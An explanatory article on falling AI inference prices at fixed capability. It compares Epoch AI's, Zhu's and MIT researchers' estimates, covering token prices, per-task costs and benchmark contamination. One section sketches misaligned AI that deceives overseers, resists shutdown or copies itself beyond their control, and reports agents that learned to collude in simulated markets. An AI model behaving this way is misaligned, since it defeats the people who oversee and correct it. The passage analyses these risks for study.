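# Falling AI inference prices at fixed capability and the number of AI copies in use

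## Inference prices, fixed capability and running copies

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer, a translation or a piece of code. Each use occupies computer chips for some time, so it costs money. For a constant level of performance, most estimates that follow the cheapest suitable models find that this cost has fallen several-fold to more than tenfold a year. The same budget can therefore run more AI systems at once, and people who could not afford a capable system before may now be able to. Some safety researchers think that a large population of AI systems poses dangers that a single system does not. The argument linking lower prices to these dangers has several steps, all of which use the terms below.

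### What a user pays for

Before a model can be used for inference, a developer trains it by feeding it very large amounts of data and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer pays this cost once, however many people use the model, while the total cost of inference grows with every request.

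Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls this property "train-once-deploy-many". Developers commonly train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) on tens of thousands of graphics processors, or GPUs, but one running instance needs only a few dozen. Let *T* be the computing power used to train the model and *I* the computing power used to run it. Doubling *I* doubles the number of running instances, so output is proportional to *I*. A better-trained model also needs less inference for the same result, so Epoch AI models output as proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*. Its earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If *c* is 1, doubling both *T* and *I* quadruples output. More training can replace inference only over a few orders of magnitude, and the formula leaves out any effect of the extra output on prices. It still explains why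 a developer might spend more on training to make each later use cheaper.

Providers measure use in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. In English, 100 tokens make about 75 words, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Providers charge separate rates for input tokens (what the user sends) and output tokens (what the model writes), normally quoted per million. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The user does not see these reasoning tokens in the answer but pays for them as output, so even a short reply can be expensive.

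Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the example of a one-hour coding session in which Claude Opus 5.5 reads 50,000 tokens at $4 per million and writes 15,000 at $20 per million. The tokens cost $0.50 ($0.20 for reading and $0.30 for writing), and Anthropic charges another $0.08 for the hour of session time.

To compare models with a single number, analysts often blend the input and output rates at three to one, which gives $8 per million tokens for Opus 5.5. But even one model has several prices. Anthropic halves the rates for customers who can wait for their results and doubles them for a faster mode, so a million output tokens from Opus 5.5 can cost $10, $20 or $40. Input that the provider has recently processed and stored costs a twentieth of the normal input rate. Different models can also split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

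### Three different prices

People who say that AI is getting cheaper, or dearer, may have any of three quantities in mind.

One price is what a seller charges per token for a particular named model. Sellers often leave it unchanged. Anthropic charged $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens for its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, and still did in June 2026. It planned to raise Claude Sonnet 5's prices from $2 and $10 to $3 and $15 on September 1, 2026, but dropped the plan. Sellers do sometimes cut the price of an existing model. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, went from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $20 in September 2022.

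Analysts can also track the price of a fixed capability. They pick a level of performance, usually a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, which may be a different model each time. Epoch AI did this for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33%. In December 2024, Phi 4 cost $0.12 and scored 53%. The price of matching GPT-4's score would have fallen even if GPT-4's own price had not changed. The rate of decline depends heavily on the benchmark and the method. It is 5- to 10-fold a year in *The Price of Progress* (2025) and 9- to 900-fold a year in Epoch AI's analysis.

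The price of the best available model need not fall. In June 2026, OpenAI's *API Pricing* listed GPT-5.5 at $5 for input and $30 for output. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release that September, cost $10 and $50. By November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, cost $8 and $40, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*. A customer who moved to the newest flagship each time therefore paid more per token in November than in June.

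In a hypothetical example, the best model on the market in the first year is A, which scores 60 on a benchmark and costs $10 per million tokens. In the second year, one company releases B, a small model that also scores 60, and another releases C, a large model that scores 85.

| Quantity | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Price of model A | $10 | $10 |
| Cheapest model that scores at least 60 | $10 (A) | $1 (B) |
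| Best model available | $10 (A) | $20 (C) |

In the same market, a firm that needs only a score of 60 now pays a tenth as much per token as before, while a firm that always buys the best model pays twice as much. If C also reasons at length and uses three times as many tokens on each task, the second firm's cost per task (price per token multiplied by tokens used) rises sixfold.

The fixed-capability price is the natural starting point for estimating the number of AI systems in use, because it tracks the cost of repeating work that AI can already do. It doesn't measure how many buyers are satisfied with that work. If most of them move up to C, they benefit little from the tenfold fall in price.

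### Copies, human-equivalent workers and operators

A copy is one running instance of a model, working on its own stream of tasks. Ten copies of a model can debug ten different programs at the same time. They share the same weights, but each has its own instructions and its own record of the work so far. (The few dozen GPUs that hold one set of weights can usually serve many such streams at once, so copies outnumber hardware installations.)

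How many copies a budget buys follows from one identity:

**copies affordable = budget per hour / (price per token × tokens per copy per hour)**

Suppose a buyer has a budget of $1,000 an hour, tokens cost $5 per million, and each copy uses 200,000 tokens an hour. Each copy costs $1 an hour, so the buyer can run 1,000 of them. If the price falls tenfold and nothing else changes, the buyer can run 10,000. But if the buyer also gives each copy harder work that takes more reasoning, and token use per copy rises fivefold, the budget covers only 2,000 copies, because most of the price cut has gone into more tokens per copy.

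Anthropic's coding session costs $0.50 an hour in tokens, so $1,000 would run 2,000 copies of Opus 5.5 for an hour, or about 1,700 with the charge for session time. If 40,000 of the 50,000 input tokens come from storage at the reduced rate, the total drops to about $0.43 an hour and the number of copies rises to about 2,300. An agent that works without pause could easily use far more tokens than this session, which would reduce the number of copies proportionally.

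The identity accounts only for money. It assumes that the provider has enough chips to serve the order at the stated price, which is reasonable for a small customer but wrong for all customers at once. It also ignores providers' caps on how many requests a customer may send. Finally, it takes the budget as given, although a buyer might well spend less, or much more, when prices fall.

Copies are an awkward unit for comparing AI with a workforce, because a copy can work faster than a person and does not need to stop at night. A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI output that matches one person's working day on tasks the AI can do. Suppose a copy finishes in one hour what takes a person four, and runs for 24 hours. It does 96 human hours of work, or twelve eight-hour days, and counts as twelve human-equivalent workers. This measure covers only tasks the AI can do, so twelve human-equivalent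 workers at checking invoices are not equivalent to twelve employees, who can also telephone the supplier or notice that the procedure is unnecessary.

An operator is a person or organisation that runs AI systems and decides what they do. The operator may be the developer, which often uses its own models internally, or a shop that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. The number of operators can change independently of the number of copies. One company might run a million copies, or a million households might run one each, and supervising them would be very different in the two cases.

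### Misaligned AI, alone and in numbers

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend. This can happen when the training goal is a poor substitute for the real one, or when the model learns the wrong lesson from good examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Definitions differ on whether misalignment requires harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the word only when a system knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent, while other recent definitions cover any unauthorised or deceptive behaviour, harmful or not. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that a bad outcome is not by itself evidence of misalignment, because then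 every failure would count and nobody could test the claim. This is especially relevant to groups of AI systems, which may produce a bad outcome even when no member is misaligned.

In a single-system scenario, the danger comes from one AI that is both capable and misaligned. It might deceive its overseers, resist shutdown or copy itself to hardware they do not control. The danger depends on what the system can do, what it tends to do and what access its operator has given it. Cheap inference is secondary because one copy is enough to start causing harm, although it could help the system later if it needed many copies of itself to carry out a plan.

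In a population-level scenario, the danger depends on there being many systems, and their number alone can be enough to create it. If a model takes a seriously harmful, unauthorised action once in every million hours of work, a single copy would run for an average of 114 years before doing so. Among the 10,000 copies in the example above, the first such action would come after about four days on average.

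If 10,000 copies have the same weights, an input that misleads one will probably mislead the others, so the failures may come all at once instead of one every few days. Using one copy to check another also gives less protection than it would if their faults were independent.

AI systems that each behave acceptably on their own can still cause harm when they interact. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue that agents (AI systems that pursue a goal with tools and little supervision) which would never spread misinformation independently can still pass a false belief along until it dominates the group. They cite experiments in which agents based on language models learned to divide a simulated market between them without being told to collude. In other experiments, groups of agents developed a collective bias that the agents did not show individually. *Systemic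 Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) calls this type of risk "unsafe combinations of safe components". The evidence so far comes largely from laboratory experiments and simulations, and Pierucci and colleagues want researchers to check such results against real deployments before relying on them.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that sufficient disruption by AI could cause humans to lose control even if no AI system gained it. This could happen in a population of AIs. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, was less concerned about a sudden takeoff of the first AGI (an AI with roughly human-level ability across most fields) than about many cooperating agents that outpace human oversight. This is one person's view, not a finding of the survey.

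Single-system scenarios overlap with those in which the danger comes from a population of copies. If a thousand copies of one misaligned model coordinate toward the same aim, it may make more sense to think of them as one adversary. A rough test is to imagine that only one copy is running. If most of the danger remains, it's a single-system scenario.

The claim to be tested is that lower inference prices lead to more running copies of AI systems, that more copies lead to more operators, and that more copies and operators change the risks from misaligned AI. Each step can fail. Buyers may spend the savings on better models or longer reasoning, so the number of copies may barely change. The extra copies may all go to the few companies that already run most of them. Lower prices at fixed capability also increase the number of systems at a level that was already available, so the effect on risk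 depends on whether large numbers of those systems can do serious harm while the most capable ones are still expensive and comparatively few.

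## How far the price per token has fallen

Published estimates of how fast the price per token falls at fixed capability range from about 30% a year to 99.9% a year (a 900-fold fall). Much of the difference arises because researchers measure different prices. Some track the cheapest model that reaches a chosen score, while others estimate a price index for the whole market, as economists have long done for computers. The studies also cover different periods and use different benchmarks.

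### The cheapest model that reaches a given score

Epoch AI followed the cheapest models on six benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and people's preferences between chatbots. Its researchers used record scores on each benchmark as thresholds. For each threshold, they went through the models in order of release and kept every model that reached the score at a lower price than all earlier ones. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these prices over time:

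**log(price) = a − b × time in years**

A price that falls by the same proportion every year makes a straight line on this scale, and it falls by a factor of *e*^*b* each year. The researchers required at least four prices for a fit. They left out reasoning models because these write so many more tokens than other models that their price per token is misleading.

For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, the series has six models. The last column gives the price on the fitted line.

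| Release | Model | Score | Price per million tokens | Fitted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

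The actual price fell 313-fold in 1.75 years, which works out to 313^(1/1.75), or about 27-fold a year. The fitted price fell from $53.03 to $0.08, or about 40-fold a year, which is the rate Epoch AI reports.

The two rates differ because the price did not fall steadily. It dropped from $6.00 to $0.13 between late February and early May 2024, then barely moved for seven months. The line is fitted to all six points, and the two expensive models just before the drop and the two cheap ones just after it make it steeper, so it starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. The endpoint rate is closer to what a buyer could have saved, since no qualifying model in the data cost $0.08 in December 2024, but the fitted rate depends less on which models come first and last.

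Small errors in the scores matter little. Epoch AI had no GPQA Diamond result for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so it assumed that version scored the same as the June one. When two organisations tested the same models on this benchmark, their results differed by 2.9 percentage points on average, which is enough to change whether Claude 3 Haiku qualifies. But even without Haiku, the price would have reached $0.13 by May 2024.

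The choice of benchmark makes a larger difference. Epoch AI's fitted prices imply that the price per token of matching GPT-4's score fell about 16-fold a year on MMLU (general knowledge), 37-fold on HumanEval (coding), 70-fold on MATH level 5 (hard mathematics problems) and 75-fold on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Small, cheap models may match GPT-4 in mathematics long before they match its general knowledge.

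Across all benchmarks and thresholds, the median price decline is 50-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval fell most slowly, at 9-fold a year, from $3.25 to $0.12 in 18 months. The price of matching GPT-4o's 53% on GPQA Diamond fell fastest, at 900-fold a year, but that rate extends a seven-month trend in only four models to a full year. The price fell 63-fold in those seven months, from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December. The 900-fold rate also depends heavily on Phi 4. A line through the other three models would give roughly 30-fold a year, though three prices are fewer than Epoch AI's own minimum.

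The fastest rates all come from after January 2024, close to the end of Epoch AI's data, and Epoch AI considers it less clear that they will persist. When its researchers removed the earlier models, the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, even though some of the thresholds dated from before 2024. They took this as a sign that prices had recently started falling faster.

The method also tends to produce high rates. Each series starts with a model that has just set a record, so no competitor can match it and the seller can charge a high price. The fit uses only the dates on which a cheaper model appeared, so the estimated rate would stay the same even if no cheaper model appeared for a year after the last one. Finally, developers may train models on benchmark questions by accident or tune them to do well on the tests, so a cheap model can reach GPT-4's score without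 being as useful as GPT-4.

### An index for the whole market

A threshold series leaves out most models on sale. The simplest index that includes the rest is a matched-model index, which tracks the price of each named model from month to month and averages the changes. A new model enters the average only in its second month, when there are two prices to compare. Since sellers often keep the prices of existing models unchanged, the index can stay flat even when every new model is better value than the last.

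A hedonic index deals with this by using regression to estimate the price of a constant level of quality in each period. In the hypothetical market from the previous section, model A stayed at $10 while model B matched its score of 60 for $1. The matched-model index stays flat because A's price did not change, while the threshold price falls tenfold. A hedonic regression on log prices estimates the second-year price of a score of 60 as the geometric mean of the two models' prices, $3.16, so the hedonic price falls about threefold.

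In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated a hedonic price index for text and code models. The dataset has 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, and Zhu recovered most of the prices from archived web pages. The prices are blended three to one and exclude negotiated discounts. If those discounts have grown, actual prices have fallen faster than the index.

The regression needs one measure of quality for every model, but no benchmark covers them all. Zhu therefore estimated a capability score, θ, from 4,605 results on 64 benchmarks:

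**logit(score) = a × (θ − d) + error**

In this equation, *d* is the difficulty of the benchmark and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The logit transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. Ten of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls anchors, have enough results from both before and after July 2024 to put old and new models on the same scale.

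Zhu then regressed prices on capability:

**log(price) = α + β × θ + δ_t + error**

The coefficient β measures how much price rises with capability. The month effect δ_t is the price level in month *t* after controlling for capability, and its changes make up the index. Zhu estimated the equation in overlapping 13-month windows and chained together the last monthly change from each, because the premium for more capable models fell over the period.

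From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold (0.51 in logs). The 95% interval runs from 10% to 59% a year (0.11 to 0.89 in logs). The matched-model index fell by 7% a year (0.07 in logs), so it missed most of the decline.

The whole decline came from better models. The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, while their average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months. In the regression, that gain in capability is worth 0.58 a year in log price, and subtracting the 0.07 rise gives the 0.51 decline. The typical model was no cheaper per token in July 2026 than in January 2025, but it could do more. A buyer who wanted more copies instead of better ones had to choose a cheaper model with roughly the old capability.

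The index fell in steps when new models arrived. Half of the total change came in February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese company, contributed about a third of the February step. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) describes access to it as ten times cheaper than access to other leading models. OpenAI's small models GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini contributed almost two thirds of the September step. The prices of models already on sale hardly changed in either month.

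The price per token did not fall measurably from January to July 2026. The estimate is a rise of about 5%, with an interval from a fall of 17% to a rise of 32%, so prices may still have been falling. The average fall of 40% a year combines a large fall in 2025 with a flat first half of 2026, so it would be a poor forecast for any particular year.

These figures come from the November 2026 version of the paper. In the first version, Zhu reported a faster decline of 0.73 a year, using data up to August 2026. August was the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones, and 286 of the 295 July listings disappeared when the source changed. The typical model available in both months had not changed in price. Zhu concluded that the August fall reflected the change of source and ended the main series in July. The turnover of listings is a good reason to drop August, although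 Zhu did so after seeing the result and against a rule set in advance, which would normally be a reason for suspicion.

### Doubts about the capability scale

Zhu's rate depends on θ, an estimate of capability that is less reliable for models with few benchmark results. Zhu handled this uncertainty in three ways. The method chosen in advance draws 20 plausible capability scores for each model and combines the results. Because the draws ignore prices, they weaken the estimated link between capability and price and make the decline look slower. The second method, regression calibration, pulls the least certain scores toward the average for models that entered in the same month. The third and simplest treats each score as exact. Zhu does not know which method is correct for these data.

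The larger problem is contamination, when benchmark questions end up in a model's training data. A contaminated model scores higher on that benchmark than its general ability would suggest. Zhu had planned to test for this by comparing models released before and after each benchmark, but seven of the ten anchor benchmarks were older than nearly every model in the dataset. A backup test checked whether equally capable models from different years scored differently on the same benchmark.

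Six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test this way failed: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC (a set of school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI). This pattern is what contamination would produce, but models from different years also differ in other ways. Zhu re-estimated the index without the six, with these yearly declines in logs and 95% intervals:

| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten anchors | Without the six |
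|---|---|---|
| Plausible scores (chosen in advance) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

Without the six benchmarks, the price falls by only about 29% to 32% a year, and two of the three intervals include zero. With the method chosen in advance, the rate slows from 0.51 to 0.34, a difference within the margin of error. In the other two rows, the rate drops by about half.

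Average measured capability rose by about 1.5 standard deviations with or without the six contaminated benchmarks, and the order of the models hardly changed (the rank correlation is 0.998). But removing the benchmarks did change the distances between models, and this changed the relation between capability and price. When Zhu treated the estimates as exact and used all ten anchors, a model one standard deviation more capable typically cost 2.7 times as much. Without the six, it cost only 1.6 times as much, so the same improvement in capability counted for much less in the index.

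Any hedonic index built on benchmark scores could be this sensitive, because two scales can rank models almost identically and still give very different rates of price decline. The slower rate isn't necessarily correct. Removing the six benchmarks leaves less information for comparing older models with newer ones, and the benchmarks that passed the test may also be contaminated.

The result is also relevant to the threshold estimates, since Epoch AI used both GPQA Diamond and MMLU. But contamination of those two benchmarks can't fully explain the high rates of decline Epoch AI found. MATH level 5 narrowly passed Zhu's test, and in Epoch AI's data the price of matching GPT-4's score fell even faster on MATH level 5 than on GPQA Diamond.

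### Why the estimates are so far apart

The OECD has a quality-adjusted price index, by André and colleagues, that covers text, audio and image models. According to the OECD's *AIKoD data*, a text model's quality is a weighted sum of its benchmark scores, while a speech-recognition model's quality depends on the share of words it gets wrong. Zhu reports that the combined index fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 0.88 a year in logs. This is close to the top of Zhu's own range of 0.34 to 0.89, but the two indices cover different periods and kinds of models, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

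In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) looked at list prices without adjusting for quality. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models, while flagship prices followed no clear trend. These are rough estimates from 62 prices that Du collected by hand. Du also sorted the models into tiers partly by price, which limits how far the price within a tier can fall.

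The main estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cheapest model with GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond | March 2023 to December 2024 | 40-fold (97.5%) |
| André and colleagues, quality-adjusted index | March 2023 to January 2025 | 2.4-fold (58%) |
| Zhu, cheapest model above a fixed capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.6- to 2.3-fold (37% to 57%) |
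| Zhu, hedonic index | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (40%) |
| Zhu, matched-model index | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold (7%) |

The third row helps separate the effect of the method from the effect of the period. Much like Epoch AI, Zhu tracked the cheapest model above a fixed capability, but in 2025 and 2026. The lowest price fell 1.6-fold a year for models above the median capability of January 2025 and 2.3-fold for those above the 75th percentile, although the second figure is very uncertain. Both rates are far below even the slowest of Epoch AI's, so tracking the cheapest model does not by itself produce a fall of 40-fold a year.

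The choice of threshold explains part of the gap. Epoch AI's series start when a model sets a record, whereas 14 models already exceeded Zhu's lower threshold in January 2025 and seven exceeded the higher one. Competition had probably removed much of the premium that developers can charge for a record-setting model. The difference in period also contributes, because the sharp drop in the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond came in the spring of 2024, before Zhu's main series begins.

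Even so, the period can't explain everything. When Zhu extended the hedonic index back to February 2024, the decline was slower, at 0.26 a year in logs, with an interval that includes zero. The cheapest models fell steeply in price that spring, but the index weights every listing equally, so the many models that nobody had reason to choose any more counted just as much.

Weighting models by use would correct for this, but Zhu had usage data for only 56 models in 2025, from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. Their hedonic price fell about 7-fold a year without weights and 22-fold when weighted by tokens. The uncertainty is large (5- to 58-fold for the weighted figure), and customers of one marketplace may be unusually quick to switch. Still, the result suggests the price of what people used could have fallen much faster than the 40% a year for the whole market.

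These rates lead to very different numbers of copies. Suppose a buyer runs 1,000 copies and keeps the same budget for a year. At the end, the budget would pay for about 1,070 copies at the matched-model rate, which a buyer who never changes models can expect on average. It would pay for about 1,670 copies at Zhu's hedonic rate and about 40,000 at Epoch AI's rate for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond.

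The last figure applies only to a buyer who needs nothing better than the old score and switches whenever a cheaper model reaches it. It is also unlikely to apply to the same score for long, since another year at 40-fold would have taken Phi 4's price from $0.12 to a third of a cent per million tokens. The higher rates are more plausible for a capability that has only just appeared and is still expensive. All three figures hold only if each copy uses as many tokens as before, and Zhu's data do not show that the price per completed task fell.

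## What it costs to complete a task

Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task because two models can use very different numbers of tokens to complete it, a problem that grew with reasoning models. Suppose model D costs $2 per million output tokens and uses 40,000 of them to solve a problem, while model E costs $10 per million and uses 3,000. Ignoring input tokens, the solution costs 8 cents with D and 3 cents with E, although E's price per token is five times as high.

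*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the total cost of running eight frontier reasoning models on nine kinds of task, including competition mathematics, science questions and code generation. In 21.8% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, in the worst case 28 times as much. These comparisons don't hold the score constant, so the model that cost less in total may sometimes have given worse answers.

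To track the cost of a fixed capability, analysts need the number of tokens each model used as well as its prices:

**cost per task = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price**

They then look for the cheapest option at a fixed score, as with the price per token. Many models can reason at several levels of effort. Each level counts as a separate option because it has its own score and cost.

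Failed attempts cost money too. If a model solves 60% of problems and each attempt costs $1, a correct answer costs $1.67 on average. At a fixed score, counting failed attempts raises the cost by the same proportion every year, so it doesn't change how fast the cost falls.

### The cost of running a benchmark

*The Price of Progress*, by four MIT researchers, calculates what it would have cost to run each model on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The researchers took token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark records and prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. They used the lowest price any provider charged for each model and added a data point whenever that price changed, which gave 138 points for 93 models on GPQA Diamond.

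They then fitted this regression to each benchmark:

**log(benchmark cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time in years + error**

Here β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at a constant score. For GPQA Diamond, it is about −1.67, so the cost falls by a factor of about 5.3 each year.

The main estimates use only models on the price-performance frontier, leaving out any model if an earlier one had scored higher for less money. The other two benchmarks are a practice version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to fix real software bugs. The table gives the yearly reduction factors with 90% intervals.

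| Benchmark | Frontier models | All models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8 (2.1 to 6.8) |
| AIME | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0 (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32) | 1.6 (0.4 to 6.9) |

A factor below 1 means that cost rose, so the SWE-bench interval for frontier models runs from a rise of almost half each year to a 32-fold fall. These data therefore don't show that fixing software bugs became cheaper. The estimate uses only 13 data points and depends on the price of cached tokens, which are stored input that providers sell at a reduced rate. Cached tokens make up much of the cost of SWE-bench. Their historical prices are not available, so the researchers applied current prices to the whole period.

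The other two intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because the regression treats every point as independent even though several may belong to the same model at different prices. Dropping the models that were worse value than their predecessors makes the decline steeper. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that a cost-conscious buyer would not pick those models, and they suggest that developers may have designed them for other purposes, such as speed. The frontier rate is therefore the better estimate for a cost-conscious buyer, while the rate for all models is closer to what happened across the market.

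High scores on GPQA Diamond became cheaper to achieve much faster than low ones. When the researchers grouped models by score, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the top group and 1.7-fold in the bottom group. They found no good fit for scores between 40% and 60%, where the cost dropped suddenly. Open-weight models, whose prices stay closer to the cost of running them, did not show the same drop, so the researchers suspect that competition caused the sudden drop.

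All of these rates except the 31-fold one are far below the 40-fold annual fall in the price per token that Epoch AI found for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond. The MIT researchers give three reasons, but don't estimate how much each contributes: they count the extra tokens that newer models use, their data start a year later, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Rates still differ widely between benchmarks when whole tasks are counted. Erol and colleagues, whom the MIT researchers cite, found that the expected cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 and 3.2-fold a year on the 2024 AIME.

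### The cheapest route to each score

Epoch AI has since also moved from measuring the price of tokens to measuring the cost of tasks. In *The Plunging Price of Thought*, published in September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, they used the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit that reached each level.

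Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an account on a Portuguese technology site, reports that they used five benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the practice AIME, chess puzzles, "mystery game" puzzles and the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The cost fell by 39% to 43% a quarter on the games, or 7- to 9-fold a year, and by 50% to 52% a quarter on mathematics, or 16- to 19-fold a year. The mathematics rates fall within the MIT interval for the AIME.

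One example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond after correcting for guessing. Because guessing gets a quarter of the four-option questions right, this equals 81.25% correct answers. OpenAI's o3 reached this score at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004 per question. This 725-fold drop works out to at least 80-fold a year, far faster than the average across the five benchmarks.

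The age of the capability probably explains much of this difference. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the cost of matching a record score fell by about 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. Those rates are equivalent to about a 75-fold decline per year at first and less than a fivefold decline per year later. If the decline slows steadily over those two years, a capability becomes about 37 times cheaper in its first year and another nine times cheaper in its second. The pattern is clear in only three of the five benchmarks, but it resembles the gap between the top and bottom groups in the MIT data.

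Emberson and Roodman suggest that prices fell fast at first because record-setting models sell at a premium, but they did not test this. If they are right, part of that early fall came out of sellers' profits, and the cost of producing the answers has fallen more slowly than the price.

As with the price per token, the 13-fold rate applies only to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest suitable option, and tuning models to the tests may inflate it. Emberson and Roodman warn against reading their numbers as exact, because they have only three years of data and could reasonably average it in several ways. They still consider it indisputable that the price fell very fast.

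Their measurements support a total fall of a few thousand-fold, since a 13-fold fall each year for three years comes to about 2,200-fold. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes a fall of hundreds of thousands of times within five years, but explains that the figures before 2023 are extrapolated from the later trend and outside research.

### An inconclusive result for the wider market

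Emberson and Roodman follow the cheapest options. Zhu tried to estimate the cost per task for the wider market, with the same hedonic regression as for the price per token. The cost per task was each model's list price multiplied by the output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Zhu estimated the yearly change in three ways, which begin in different months because a longer regression window takes longer to fill:

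| Method | Period | Yearly change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regression for all months | April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| Overlapping 7-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| Overlapping 13-month windows | March 2026 to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

Two of the central estimates show a rise and one shows a fall, and every interval includes zero. Zhu concluded that the data are not enough to tell a rise from a fall, and withdrew a per-task result that had appeared in the first version of the paper.

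Most of the problems come from the token counts, which Artificial Analysis measured only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu had to apply them to all earlier months, so 66% of the observations combine a price from before July 2026 with a token count measured later. If a provider updated a model so that it used fewer reasoning tokens, the series would not show the saving.

Emberson and Roodman's estimate of a 13-fold fall is a fall of 92%, which lies outside all three intervals. The two results may not conflict, because the studies cover mostly different models. In Emberson and Roodman's data, 87 models were at some point the cheapest way to reach some level of performance between April 2025 and July 2026. Zhu has per-task costs for only 14 of them, covering 54 of the 578 months they spent in that position, summed across models. Zhu therefore says that the per-task data cannot test the 13-fold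 decline. The cheapest way to get a given result could have become much cheaper while the typical model on sale did not.

### The rising cost of record performance

Setting a new benchmark record has become more expensive, even as matching old results has become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running the best available model on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and the AIME rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. The range is rough because only seven models set a record on GPQA Diamond and only five on each of the others.

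The cost of setting a record score can rise while the price of inference falls, because a small gain in performance may require much more inference. The MIT researchers give an example in which inference becomes 10 times cheaper but gaining the next percentage point takes 100 times as much inference, so the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. In an extreme case from December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

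The average cost of running a benchmark has not fallen either. It stayed roughly constant on SWE-bench Verified and rose on GPQA Diamond, because evaluators kept testing larger models that reason at greater length. One run of SWE-bench now costs thousands of dollars for some models. Among models that were ever on the GPQA Diamond frontier, the median cost of a full run was $0.08.

### Whether high inference costs last

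Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that inference has become a lasting economic burden. His argument concerns reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Jean-Stanislas Denain summarises and replies to this argument in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

Ord claims that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. To benefit from the training, users have to pay for those longer outputs each time they use the model.

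Ord also claims that reinforcement learning gives poor returns by itself. He compares two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. On AIME problems, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as far. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore take two such increases, or 10,000 times more training. If this is right, further progress has to come largely from longer reasoning, which users pay for on every task.

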